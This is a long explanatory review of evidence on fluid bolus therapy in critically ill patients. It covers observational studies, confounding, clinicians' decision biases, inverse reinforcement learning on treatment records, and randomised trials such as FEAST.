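*Physiological changes after fluid bolus therapy in cardiac surgery patients* tries to estimate the effect of boluses without randomising, by using a matched comparison group. Cardiac output rose by at most 0.2 litres a minute, or 4%, after a bolus and stayed flat in the comparison group. Average MAP rose by no more than 0.6 mm Hg after a bolus, compared with 1.1 mm Hg without one. Perfusion pressure fell by 1.1 mm Hg immediately after the bolus and took 25 minutes to recover, while it rose by 1.1 mm Hg in the comparison group. Urine output fell in both groups, by about 11% with a bolus and 13% without.

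So these boluses raised blood flow slightly but didn't raise pressure. This may be partly because staff adjust vasopressors to keep MAP near its target, in which case a useful bolus would lead to a lower drug dose. But a score that combines the doses of these drugs fell by 9 points after boluses and by nearly 16 points without them. Either the fluid didn't help, or experienced doctors withheld it from patients they judged to be already recovering. Matching on recorded measurements can't rule out the second explanation. The patients were also much less ill than the woman, and only around 2% died in intensive care.

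Some of the more useful evidence on urine output comes from the Fluid and Catheter Treatment Trial, which compared liberal with conservative fluid treatment in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs. Its protocol called for boluses of 15 ml/kg, about a litre for the woman. In *Response to fluid boluses in the fluid and catheter treatment trial* (2015), Lammi, Aiello and colleagues looked back at 127 of the patients and counted a bolus as effective if cardiac output, adjusted for body size, rose by at least 15%. Inkinen, Selander and colleagues (2020) review this earlier work in *Noninterventional follow‐up vs fluid bolus in RESPONSE to oliguria* and report that urine output did not rise significantly within four hours.

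Inkinen and colleagues also describe two smaller studies with conflicting results. In one, boluses didn't increase urine output in patients with septic shock. In the other, urine output rose by about half after a median of 1,224 ml of fluid, both in patients with oliguria and in patients with AKI. That rise would take the woman from 25 ml an hour to about 38, just above her oliguria threshold of 35, so the reading would look normal. But over four hours she would pass only an extra 50 ml of urine after receiving more than a litre of fluid, and nearly all of that fluid would still be in her body. Some of the rise might have happened anyway. In the RESPONSE pilot trial, which randomised patients, urine output did not differ between the groups from the third hour onward.

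In the study of intensivists' expectations, doctors predicted the effects of boluses beforehand. For boluses given mainly for low pressure, the predicted MAP was typically 2.6 mm Hg above the measured one just after the bolus and 1.3 mm Hg above it an hour later. The median error for urine output was zero, although individual predictions were often well off. The sample is small, but the results count against the idea that doctors give fluid because they greatly overestimate its immediate effects.

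### Fluid overload and later outcomes

A bolus's effect on blood pressure may be gone within an hour, but the water stays until the patient excretes it or a machine removes it. Boluses can make up as much as half the fluid a patient receives in a day, and the rest comes from maintenance fluid, nutrition and dissolved drugs. Most studies of later outcomes therefore look at total fluid overload rather than individual boluses. The woman's fluid overload was 4.3% of her body weight at midnight.

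*Associations between fluid overload and outcomes in critically ill patients* (Hayashi, Shimazui and colleagues, 2023) calculated fluid overload every hour for three days in 1,120 adults with AKI at one Japanese hospital, and tested whether each hour's value predicted death in hospital within 90 days. *Fluid balance and urine volume are independent predictors of mortality* (Teixeira, Garzotto and colleagues, 2013) studied 132 patients with AKI, half of whom died, in ten Italian units. It used each patient's average daily fluid balance over the whole stay.

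| Study and measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Hayashi and colleagues, odds of death per 1% overload at 72 hours | 1.08 (1.06 to 1.10) | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.07) |
| Teixeira and colleagues, hazard of death per extra litre a day | 1.99 (1.68 to 2.36) | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.09) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Hayashi and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, whether sepsis had caused the AKI, and APACHE II, a general severity score. Teixeira and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, diabetes, hypertension, sepsis, diuretic use, urine volume and the SOFA score without its kidney component. They also fitted a model in which the effect of fluid balance could vary with urine volume. That model gave a ratio of 1.33, which describes patients at one level of urine volume and so isn't directly comparable with 1.67.

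These associations are large enough to matter. Suppose the woman still had 4.3% fluid overload at 72 hours, and that her risk of death with no overload would have been 30%. An odds ratio of 1.04 for each percentage point would raise her risk to about 34%. If the overload caused that increase, the added risk would be enough to cancel the benefit of a modest improvement in blood pressure.

The hourly data give one reason to be cautious about the figure. Hayashi and colleagues found that, before adjustment, fluid overload predicted death from the first hour in intensive care, with an odds ratio of 1.34 for each percentage point. An hour is very little time for extra fluid to do that much damage, and it seems more likely that the patients who received the most fluid in that hour had arrived in the worst condition. After adjustment, the association was significant only from the 27th hour.

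Another reason is that fluid balance depends on output as well as intake. A patient can accumulate 3 litres because her doctor gave too much or because her kidneys had already stopped working, and the percentage is the same. Averaging over the whole stay, as Teixeira and colleagues did, makes the problem worse. Patients who recover start to pass large volumes of urine, so a low average may be a result of recovery. They also found that patients who received diuretics had a quarter of the hazard of death, after adjustment. The drugs are unlikely to have an effect that large, and doctors probably gave them to patients who were stable enough to tolerate them.

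Adjusting for urine volume helps because it partly separates fluid given from fluid not excreted. Teixeira and colleagues also cite an analysis of 306 patients with AKI from the ARDS fluid trial, in which overload predicted death whether or not patients had oliguria. Failing kidneys therefore probably do not fully explain the association. Hofer, Pitteloud and colleagues (2026) avoid the averaging problem by measuring fluid balance at a fixed point, day three. According to the commentary by Zoccali and Mallamaci (2026), they relate it to days alive without life support. But a low balance on day three can still be an early sign of recovery.

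The direction of cause is even harder to establish for AKI and kidney recovery. Congestion could plausibly slow the kidneys' recovery, and kidneys that recover slowly certainly leave more fluid in the body. We would expect an association between fluid overload and late recovery in either case, so even a large one wouldn't show which causes the other.

Retained water also creates a bias in the other direction, because it dilutes creatinine and could hide some of the harm that fluid causes. Suppose the woman's body held 35 litres of water before her illness and now holds 38. If a kidney injury would otherwise have raised her creatinine from 1.0 to 1.3 mg/dl, the laboratory will report about 1.2. This rise is below the 0.3 mg/dl criterion for kidney injury, so a study that relies on creatinine alone would count her kidneys as uninjured.

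### Confounding by indication

In the study of oliguria by Vincent and colleagues, patients who needed renal replacement therapy had 51% higher odds of death than other patients, after adjustment for severity of illness and many other factors. Doctors start dialysis when the kidneys have failed badly, and such patients die more often, so hardly anyone would take this as evidence that dialysis kills people. The same reasoning applies to fluid, but it is easier to overlook because fluid could plausibly cause harm.

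An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how large the error can be. Here fluid has no effect at all on survival.

| | Much fluid | Little fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 100 patients, 10 die (10%) | 400 patients, 40 die (10%) |
| Severe illness | 400 patients, 160 die (40%) | 100 patients, 40 die (40%) |
| All patients | 500 patients, 170 die (34%) | 500 patients, 80 die (16%) |

Mortality is twice as high among patients given a lot of fluid only because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill. The same pattern could hide a real benefit. If a lot of fluid cut mortality by a tenth in both groups, to 9% in the less ill and 36% in the severely ill, overall mortality among patients given a lot of fluid would still be about 31%, nearly double the 16% among those given little.

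If researchers know which patients are severely ill, they can compare patients of equal severity, and the false difference disappears. In practice they rely on a severity score, which misclassifies some patients. Suppose the score classifies 80% of patients correctly, regardless of how much fluid they received. Among patients it labels as mild, 25% die with much fluid and 12% with little. Among those it labels as severe, the figures are 38% and 25%. The gap has shrunk only from 18 percentage points to about 13, so most of the error remains after an adjustment that looks reasonable.

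In Hayashi and colleagues' study, adjusting for four variables lowered the estimate from 1.08 to 1.04, removing about half of the association. Adjusting for a fuller set might remove the rest or leave it unchanged, and we can't tell which from the data. The researchers say they can't identify a causal relationship.

Confounding can also make fluid look beneficial. Cecconi and colleagues cite a retrospective study of sepsis in which patients who received more fluid in the first three hours were less likely to die. Perhaps early fluid saves lives and later accumulation is deadly, which would fit the physiology reasonably well. But the association could also arise because alert hospitals give both fluid and antibiotics sooner, or because doctors hold back fluid from patients with heart failure, who are already at high risk of dying.

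Treatment that unfolds over a day is harder to analyse. The woman's MAP of 59 at three in the afternoon led to her second bolus and was also a sign of how ill she was, so an analysis of that bolus has to adjust for it. But her first bolus may have affected the same reading, and adjusting for it can then hide part of the first bolus's effect. An ordinary regression can't adjust for the reading when estimating the second bolus's effect without risking this error for the first. Other statistical methods can, but they depend on the records containing everything that influenced the doctor's choice, including how the patient looked.

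They also need similar patients who were treated differently, and there may be few of these. In the heart surgery study, 87% of patients received at least one bolus. The larger numbers in FENICE II should make estimates of these associations more precise, but they don't remove confounding. To estimate the effect of the fluid itself, researchers need some patients to get less of it for reasons unrelated to how ill they are, which randomisation achieves.

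## Why clinicians treat the number

Doctors give most boluses for low blood pressure or low urine output, and in FENICE about half the patients got more fluid whether or not the first bolus seemed to work. Researchers have studied a few of the several explanations for this in fluid decisions. The others come from research on different medical decisions, and it's unclear how well they apply to fluids. The doctors may also be right to treat patients this way.

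### What changes a fluid decision

The most direct evidence comes from a vignette experiment by Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*. They sent written cases to US members of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, and 550 clinicians answered at least one. Six of the cases described a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure, and the clinician could give more fluid, start a vasopressor, do both or do neither. The researchers randomly varied the MAP (52, 58 or 64 mm Hg) and how much fluid the patient had already received. In some cases they also varied details such as kidney function or the trend in lactate.

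| Fluid already given | Chose more fluid | Started a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 litres | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| 5 litres | 17.5% | 92.7% |

The volume already given mattered more than anything else. MAP had only a small effect on decisions about fluid. Its effect on vasopressors was larger, with 85% of clinicians starting one at a MAP of 52 and 59% at 64. When the patient had signs of fluid overload (swelling and full neck veins), 26.5% gave more fluid, compared with 66.9% when the patient looked dry.

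These clinicians seem to have had a limit of somewhere between two and five litres in mind, and low pressure, which every patient in these cases had, was a reason to give fluid up to that limit. They weren't simply giving fluid until the pressure returned to normal. By nine in the evening the woman has had 3.1 litres, and the same clinicians would probably disagree about her third bolus.

Acute kidney injury, rising lactate and a history of heart failure had no detectable effect on the fluid decision. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that signs of organ trouble have little influence on it. But some clinicians may give more fluid for an injured kidney and others less, and the average would hide both effects. Answers still varied between cases among clinicians who saw the same volume each time. Only 4.9% of the members who received the survey took part, and written cases leave out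 much of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

Treatment records hint that doctors have different prescribing habits. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tried to predict doses from the recorded condition of 33,779 patients, and their predictions were much less accurate for fluid than for vasopressors. Fluid doses may depend more on who prescribes them. Another explanation they give is that vasopressor doses are very often zero and therefore easy to predict.

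### Fast feedback and slow outcomes

A doctor sees a patient's blood pressure change within the hour, but any lasting kidney damage becomes clear only after the patient has left the unit. This difference in timing probably influences what doctors aim for, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

*Defining the characteristics and expectations of fluid bolus therapy* (Glassford, Mårtensson and colleagues, 2016) reports 3,138 answers from intensive care doctors in 30 countries about what counts as a response to a bolus. Most accepted a rise in MAP of more than 10 mm Hg, a fall in heart rate of more than 10 beats a minute, more than 10 ml of extra urine an hour, or a set change in lactate or in the oxygen content of venous blood. None of these is an organ outcome, but the questionnaire asked only about physiological measurements, so the doctors could not have named one. The woman's first bolus in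 intensive care raised her MAP by 9 mm Hg, just short of the pressure threshold, but met the threshold for urine.

Quick feedback doesn't seem to make doctors good even at predicting what the monitor will show. In *An observational study of intensivists’ expectations and effects of fluid boluses*, 25% of the predictions of MAP at the end of the bolus came within 5% of the measured value, compared with only 8% of the predictions of urine output an hour later.

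Effects over longer periods must be even harder to learn from experience. Park and colleagues trained models on two million hours of records to predict how ill patients would be 6 to 18 hours later. Adding the doses of fluid and vasopressors hardly improved the predictions. The models may have made poor use of the doses, or the doses may have varied too little between similar patients. Still, if the effect is that hard to find in 33,779 patients, a doctor is unlikely to notice it in the few hundred she treats.

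Clinicians may also treat the number because doing so is satisfying. According to an unsigned commentary from Intensive Care Network, an education site, changing a patient's numbers is attractive because clinicians "feel powerful and effective". This is plausible, but an opinion. None of these studies tested whether doctors give less fluid after being told about their patients' later kidney function.

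### Crediting the treatment for the recovery

Low readings often recover whatever the doctor does, so a doctor who gives a bolus may wrongly credit it for the recovery. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, tested for this kind of error in 1,497 members of the public. Participants read about someone who had tried a dubious remedy and then felt either slightly better or no different. In one scenario, a balding man used horse shampoo despite a statement that it doesn't promote hair growth. When his hair seemed better, 65% of participants advised him to continue, compared with 7% when it hadn't changed.

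Professionals made the same error to a lesser degree. A researcher posing as a customer asked 100 pharmacists about taking vitamin B12 for tiredness. When the customer said they felt better, 82% recommended continuing, compared with 63% when the customer did not. The study didn't test decisions about fluid, so applying it to boluses is an extrapolation.

The simplest version of that extrapolation fits the FENICE data badly. A doctor who credits the bolus should be keener to give another after a good response, but the doctors in FENICE were not. The error might instead gradually strengthen a doctor's general confidence in boluses over many patients. Doctors would have many chances to make it, because in the pilot trial *Non-interventional follow-up versus fluid bolus in RESPONSE to oliguria*, low urine output lasted only two hours longer in patients whose doctors waited than in those who got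 a bolus.

### Action bias, blame and the night shift

Commission bias, or action bias, is a preference for doing something over doing nothing. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a paper on how to teach prescribing, gives the example of a trainee who treats a bladder infection as a kidney infection to be safe. It also warns that researchers have found some prescribing biases only in hypothetical cases. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, found three studies that identified commission bias in surgery and linked it to patient harm.

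Doctors can also make the opposite error through omission bias, which means judging harm from one's own action as worse than the same harm from inaction. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found this bias in three articles on emergency care outside hospital. A doctor with this bias would hold fluid back, so we can't assume from research elsewhere that bias makes doctors more likely to give boluses.

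The vignette experiment doesn't settle whether clinicians have a bias toward action. Only 9 of the 498 clinicians who completed all six cases never gave fluid. But every patient had low blood pressure, so doing nothing would have been odd, and clinicians switched to vasopressors as the volume of fluid already given rose. A good test of action bias would need patients for whom waiting is a reasonable choice.

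The study of intensivists' expectations gives a better hint. For 5 of the 36 boluses given mainly for low pressure, the doctor expected hardly any change in MAP. These patients' median MAP was already 69. The researchers did not test any explanations, but they suggest that boluses may be a norm in intensive care, that colleagues may expect them, or that a bolus seems harmless. They also suggest that the doctors may have hoped only to prevent a further fall, or predicted cautiously because someone was checking.

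The idea that clinicians treat the number because they fear blame has some support, though from a very different setting. *Cognitive biases and moral characteristics of healthcare workers and their treatment approach* surveyed hospital staff who care for people with advanced dementia. Staff who worried about how their seniors would react to palliative care tended to favour a less palliative approach, after adjustment for profession, experience and rank. A junior doctor who leaves a MAP of 59 untreated overnight may have a similar worry, but nobody appears to have measured it in decisions about giving fluid.

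The evidence on alarms and handovers is weaker still. A bolus may be the quickest way to silence a pressure alarm, and a doctor may prefer to hand over a patient with a MAP of 67 rather than 59. *Fluid bolus practices in a large Australian intensive care unit* (Avard and Zhang, 2016) audited 234 patients and found that junior doctors working between 4 pm and 8 am prescribed most of the bolus fluid. But those hours make up two thirds of the day, and juniors probably do much of the prescribing then. The audit doesn't isolate the effect of an alarm or a change of shift.

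### SEP-1 and other institutional pressures

Hospitals and governments also set targets for fluid. In 2015, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance for older Americans, introduced SEP-1, the US government's quality measure for sepsis. A hospital passes for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies. For patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate, one step is to give 30 ml/kg of fluid early. The agency publishes hospitals' results and, from the 2026 fiscal year, also uses them in setting payments. Clinicians can give less fluid if they document a reason, but giving the full volume is less work. The measure rewards staff for giving the fluid on time, regardless of the patient's kidney function three months later.

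The financial incentive could well influence doctors, and some of the survey evidence is consistent with this. About three quarters of the clinicians surveyed by Munroe and colleagues said they usually give 2 to 3 litres at first, which is roughly 30 ml/kg for an average adult. When they wanted more information about a case, they most often asked for the patient's weight. But the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guideline suggests the same volume, and the researchers didn't ask clinicians for their reasons, so the survey can't separate the effect of the financial incentive from that of ordinary medical advice.

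SEP-1 can't be the main reason that doctors treat the number, though. FENICE collected its data in 46 countries in 2013, before the measure existed. The measure also covers only the first hours of care. The woman had received her 30 ml/kg before she reached intensive care, so the measure didn't require any of her three later boluses. A fixed volume may even encourage doctors to stop giving fluid once they reach it, which would fit the drop in enthusiasm between two litres and five.

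Concern about delay creates other institutional pressures. In *Facilitators and barriers of appropriate and timely initiation of intravenous fluids*, an Australian expert panel agreed on 18 factors related to prompt fluid treatment for sepsis in emergency departments. Among other strategies, it supported letting nurses start fluid themselves. This is probably sensible for the first litre, but it also makes giving fluid the default.

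Vasopressors can be harder to arrange than fluid. *Fluid management of emergency department patients with sepsis*, a survey of Danish staff, notes that starting one usually means calling an anaesthetist and moving the patient to intensive care, which may lead doctors to give more fluid instead. Doctors elsewhere have traditionally put in a central line first and given fluid to support blood pressure in the meantime. This may be changing, at least in the United States. In Munroe and colleagues, clinicians who chose a vasopressor for a patient with only ordinary drips in place were willing to start it through one of these 91% of the time.

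### The case for treating blood pressure first

Aiming at MAP may simply be good medicine, in which case none of these explanations is needed. Very low pressure can kill within hours, before the lungs and kidneys could benefit from limiting fluid. The harm from extra fluid is uncertain and comes later, and doctors can remove the fluid with diuretics or dialysis once the patient is stable.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a doctor cares equally about early and late deaths, and believes that a bolus will prevent 10 deaths today per 1,000 patients like hers. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the extra fluid is harmful, in which case it would cause 40 later deaths per 1,000, but she expects that removing the fluid in time would prevent half of them. The expected later harm is 0.25 × 40 × 0.5 = 5 deaths per 1,000, so she should give the bolus. If she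 thought the chance of harm was 75%, the expected later harm would be 15 deaths per 1,000, and she should withhold it.

The vignette results fit this account fairly well. Clinicians became much less willing to give fluid as the total rose and when they saw signs of overload, as expected if they were weighing a shrinking benefit against a growing risk. Munroe and colleagues also point to two large trials in which patients did about equally well with more fluid or less, so a doctor can doubt the harm without ignoring clear evidence.

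The account is much less convincing for a patient whose MAP is already 69. It also doesn't explain why the use of further fluid in FENICE was unrelated to how patients responded to the first bolus. The option of removing fluid later is least useful for patients with failing kidneys, because diuretics may not work for them and dialysis has risks. Treating pressure first seems reasonable for the woman when her MAP is 58 in the morning, but by her third bolus the argument depends much more on what her doctor believes about fluid.

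### Inferring goals from recorded decisions

Surveys depend on what doctors say they would do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out their goals from what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy. The inverse method starts with the doctors' recorded decisions and searches for a reward function R under which their policy does at least as well as any other:

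E[G under the doctors' policy] ≥ E[G under π], for every policy π

where G is the return calculated with R. In a typical version, the algorithm guesses a reward function, finds a policy that scores well on it, and compares that policy's treatment decisions with the doctors'. It then adjusts the reward function and repeats the process until the two sets of decisions are hard to tell apart. To do this, it needs some way to estimate what would have happened under treatments that patients didn't receive, and it has to estimate this from the same confounded records.

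In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) applied the method to 16,502 adults treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided each stay into half-hour steps and sorted fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 actions. The reward depended on five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. The algorithm split each measurement into three ranges and could assign a separate reward to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

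The inferred reward was lowest when pressure and urine output were low and heart rate was high, and highest when pressure and urine output were normal or high. Creatinine had little influence. An intensive care doctor who reviewed the results agreed that pressure and urine output were the main targets of these treatments. He was surprised that the cut-off for low pressure was about 47 mm Hg, but thought doctors might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47.

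This is only weak evidence that doctors treat the number, because the set-up allowed few other answers. Survival, fluid overload and kidney function at 90 days were not among the five measurements, so the algorithm couldn't have identified them as goals. Creatinine changes over days and would be hard to link to any half-hour decision. The reward also left out the volume of fluid already given, which mattered most in the vignettes. The policy trained on the inferred reward matched only 64% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 74% for a policy that imitated them.

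Two related studies used the same hospital's records. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) inferred a reward from vasopressor doses in 17,898 patients with sepsis. The reward favoured a high dose when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or the platelet count was low. Doctors are unlikely to give a vasopressor to raise the platelet count. A low count is more likely a sign of severe sepsis, so the reward may reflect what prompts doctors to act rather than what they hope to achieve.

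Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, tried to avoid this problem by basing the reward on the patient's predicted condition after treatment. In 9,404 intensive care stays, the inferred reward rose as MAP climbed above 65, and fell when MAP passed 100 or lactate rose above 2. These ranges are close to those clinicians had set by hand in earlier work.

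They also fitted a simpler model, in which the reward could only rise or fall in a straight line with each measurement. It matched the doctors' decisions just as often, about 75% of the time, but implied that doctors prefer higher lactate and lower systolic pressure. The policy trained on this reward gave fluid but never vasopressors. Agreement with doctors' decisions is therefore a poor test of whether an algorithm has inferred their goals correctly.

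### Impatience or a different belief about fluid

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out that adding 1 to the reward in every state leaves the best decisions unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality above, because every policy is then equally good. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls the problem ill-posed because a policy can be optimal under many reward functions. Researchers can narrow the choice by preferring simple or plausible rewards, but they still won't know how much doctors care about the future.

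Take again the doctor who expects a bolus to prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 today. If she discounts later outcomes, she gives it when

10 > γⁿ × h

where h is the number of later deaths per 1,000 she expects the fluid to cause and n is the number of steps before they occur. Suppose they occur after ten days, or 60 steps of four hours, and compare three doctors:

| | Expected later deaths (h) | γ | Discounted harm | Decision |
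|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that fluid is harmful | 5 | 1 | 5 | Gives the bolus |
| Believes in the harm but is impatient | 15 | 0.99 | 8.2 | Gives the bolus |
| Believes in the harm and is patient | 15 | 1 | 15 | Withholds it |

The first two doctors leave identical records. More records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because a lower estimate of the harm can always explain the same choices as a lower γ. The first doctor gives early and later deaths equal weight, but an analyst who assumed that every doctor expects 15 later deaths would conclude that she gives a later death less than two thirds of the weight of an early one (10 ÷ 15).

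A convincing trial showing that fluid causes 15 later deaths per 1,000 should change the first doctor's mind, but it wouldn't change the second's.

In the studies of hypotension, Lee and colleagues fixed γ at 0.99 and Chang and colleagues fixed it at 1, so neither group estimated how much doctors discount later outcomes. Their records also stop after about three days of treatment, which leaves out any harm that appears later, such as on day ten. Chang and colleagues estimated the effects of treatment from the records and implicitly assumed that doctors expect those effects. They chose two-hour steps because fluid and vasopressors should work within that time. That is reasonable for blood pressure but too short for kidney damage.

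Discarding unusual decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, remove treatment histories that depart strongly from what other doctors do before inferring the final reward. This should help when a few doctors make mistakes, but if most doctors are wrong about fluid in the same way, the mistake stays in the data.

Researchers can't separate impatience from belief using doctors' choices alone. They could ask doctors how they expect a bolus to affect the kidneys over the following weeks, much as the study of intensivists' expectations asked about the next hour. They could also run a vignette experiment that states the later risk and varies its size and delay. Clinical notes, which some researchers have also used to learn rewards, may occasionally include a doctor's reasons.

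Without such information, developers should be wary of training a policy on a reward inferred from doctors' decisions. If doctors give fluid because they wrongly believe it is harmless, the inferred reward may not penalize the harm, as if they had known about it and accepted it. Training on that reward won't teach the policy to avoid the harm, even if the policy predicts kidney damage accurately.

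## Randomised trials of giving more fluid or less

Only one large randomised trial has compared fluid boluses with no boluses. It enrolled African children and found clear harm from the boluses. The large trials in adults compared more fluid with less, usually while doctors kept blood pressure up in both groups, and found little difference in deaths.

### FEAST

FEAST ran from 2009 to 2011 at six hospitals in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. It enrolled 3,141 children with a severe feverish illness and signs of poor blood flow, such as cold legs, a weak pulse or a very fast heartbeat. Investigators randomly assigned them to boluses of saline, boluses of albumin (a blood protein in salt solution) or no bolus. A bolus was initially 20 ml/kg over an hour, which would be 1.4 litres for the woman. Later in the trial, some children received twice that. Every child received slow maintenance fluid and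 treatment for infection.

*Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011) reported that 10.6% of the albumin group, 10.5% of the saline group and 7.3% of the group without boluses had died within 48 hours. That is about 33 extra deaths per 1,000 children given a bolus (relative risk 1.45, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.86). The monitoring committee stopped recruitment early, which tends to exaggerate effects, but the trial had already enrolled 87% of the planned children. Four weeks after enrolment, mortality in the three groups was 12.2%, 12.0% and 8.7%, so the boluses had not merely hastened deaths that would have happened within that time anyway.

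The result doesn't apply to every child in shock. The investigators excluded children with gastroenteritis, who have often lost a lot of fluid and so have the clearest need for it. They put children with severely low blood pressure in a separate group of only 29, of whom 18 died. All 29 received boluses, so FEAST can't show whether a bolus helps a child whose blood pressure is dangerously low.

### Better signs at one hour, more deaths over four days

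At first, the boluses had the effect doctors expect. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013) reports that after an hour, 43% of children in the bolus groups no longer had signs of poor blood flow, compared with 32% of the others. Children whose signs had cleared by then were less likely to die within 48 hours (4% against 10%).

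Boluses cleared these signs in an extra 11% of children, and children whose signs cleared had a 6-percentage-point lower risk of death. If boluses affected survival only by clearing these signs, they would have prevented about 7 deaths per 1,000 children. Instead, 33 more children per 1,000 died with boluses than without, which is an example of the surrogate paradox.

Maitland and colleagues also found more deaths with boluses both in children whose signs had cleared (relative risk 1.98, 0.94 to 4.17) and in those whose signs had not (1.67, 1.23 to 2.28). These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the groups formed only after treatment started. A child who recovers within an hour without a bolus may have been less ill from the start than a child who recovers with one.

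George, Kiguli and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children*, worked out when the extra deaths happened. The risk of death peaked at about the same level in all groups in the first hour or so, before most boluses had finished. It then fell more slowly in children who had received boluses, and the difference was statistically clear from 1.6 to 101 hours after randomisation. A doctor would have seen the child's legs warm up and had little reason to connect a death two days later with the fluid.

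It is still unclear why the fluid was harmful. Maitland and colleagues expected it to flood the lungs or swell the brain. A committee that did not know which treatment each child had received classified the deaths:

| Main event before death | Bolus groups | No bolus |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular collapse | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Breathing failure | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Brain | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Most of the excess was in cardiovascular collapse, which a bolus is supposed to treat. One hypothesis is that reduced blood flow protects a very sick child for a while, and that restoring it suddenly spreads toxins and inflammatory substances through the body. The investigators couldn't test this because they hadn't stored any blood samples taken after the boluses.

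Levin, Cunnington and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same trial in *Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation* (2019). They scored the children's circulation, breathing and brain function from their vital signs. An hour after the start of a bolus, the circulation score was better and the other two were worse. Boluses also diluted the blood and, because both fluids contain a lot of chloride, made it more acidic. A statistical model that included these changes accounted for all the extra deaths. But hospitals had measured acidity only at admission and at 24 hours, by which time most of the deaths had occurred, so the researchers had to estimate the one-hour values.

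They also argue that the earlier analysis overstated circulatory failure by using lactate to define it, since lactate was high largely in anaemic children. That objection is only partly right, because Maitland and colleagues used lactate to classify children on admission but not the deaths.

A recent trial makes the chloride explanation less likely. It compared saline with a balanced fluid, which contains less chloride, in more than 9,000 children treated for septic shock in five countries. NIH's *Clinical trial finds no difference in fluid treatment options for pediatric sepsis* (2026) reports no difference in meaningful outcomes. AMJ's *Balanced Fluid in Pediatric Septic Shock* reports high chloride in 49.0% of the saline group and 31.4% of the balanced group. If chloride were a major cause of death, a gap that large would probably have had some effect on survival. High chloride could still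 matter more for a child with severe anaemia and no access to a ventilator.

### Whether the harm carries over to intensive care

The children in FEAST were on ordinary wards without mechanical ventilation. More than half had malaria and about a third had severe anaemia, which makes further dilution of the blood more dangerous. An intensive care unit can treat failing breathing with a ventilator and a failing circulation with vasopressors. For these reasons, many doctors in Europe and North America have discounted the result, as Levin and colleagues describe.

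The result may still be relevant to well-equipped hospitals. The excess deaths appeared in children with and without malaria, and at every level of haemoglobin. In the sheep experiment, fluid worsened shock even though the animals also received vasopressors. Maitland and colleagues suggest that some of the need for vasopressors in well-equipped hospitals may result from earlier boluses. If so, intensive care would prevent some of the deaths, but those patients would need longer and more invasive treatment, and a trial that counted only deaths would miss that harm.

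Levin and colleagues also grouped the children by their condition on arrival. Among the least ill, 1% died without a bolus and 4% with one. Among those with the worst breathing and brain function, 26% died without a bolus and 23% with one. They defined these groups after the trial, and Maitland and colleagues found little sign that the effect depended on the type of illness. Still, a bolus would plausibly do the most net harm to patients who would have recovered without it, and many of the adults in FENICE had measurements not far from normal.

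A direct test in children with access to intensive care would help. *The SQUEEZE pilot trial* (Parker, Choong and colleagues) compared a fluid-sparing approach with usual care in 53 children at a Canadian hospital. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *SQUEEZE Trial* lists the main trial as completed, but its main results don't seem to be out as of early December 2026. According to its title, the main trial tests whether shock reverses sooner with less fluid. Given FEAST's results, faster reversal of shock wouldn't be enough to show that one approach is better.

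Nobody is likely to repeat FEAST. Levin and colleagues expect ethics committees in Africa to refuse a trial that gives boluses, and those in rich countries to refuse one that withholds them.

### Adults in Zambia

Few of the children in FEAST had low blood pressure, and a bolus might do more good in patients who have it. Andrews, Semler and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults*, studied 209 adults with low blood pressure at a large hospital in Zambia. Half received a six-hour protocol of up to 4 litres of fluid, plus dopamine (a vasopressor) if MAP stayed below 65, and a blood transfusion if they had severe anaemia. The other half received whatever treatment their doctors chose.

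Patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, compared with 2.0 litres for the other patients. In hospital, 48.1% of the protocol group died, compared with 33.0% of the others (difference 15.1 percentage points, 2.0 to 28.3). Yet the protocol group did better on one of the usual targets, lactate, which fell by a median of 1.2 mmol/l against 0.5. Systolic pressure, another usual target, was nearly the same in both groups after six hours, at 95 and 96 mm Hg.

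The true effect is probably smaller than 15 points. This was a small trial at one hospital, and chance made the groups somewhat unequal. At the start, 21% of the protocol group and 11% of the others had clearly raised pressure in the neck veins, which is a reason to be careful with fluid. More patients on the protocol also received dopamine (14% against 2%), which may be more harmful than norepinephrine, so we can't attribute all the extra deaths to fluid. Nearly 90% of the patients had HIV, most were malnourished, and only one of the 209 went to intensive care. Breathing got worse in 36% of the protocol group and 22% of the others, and a ventilator might have saved some of these patients.

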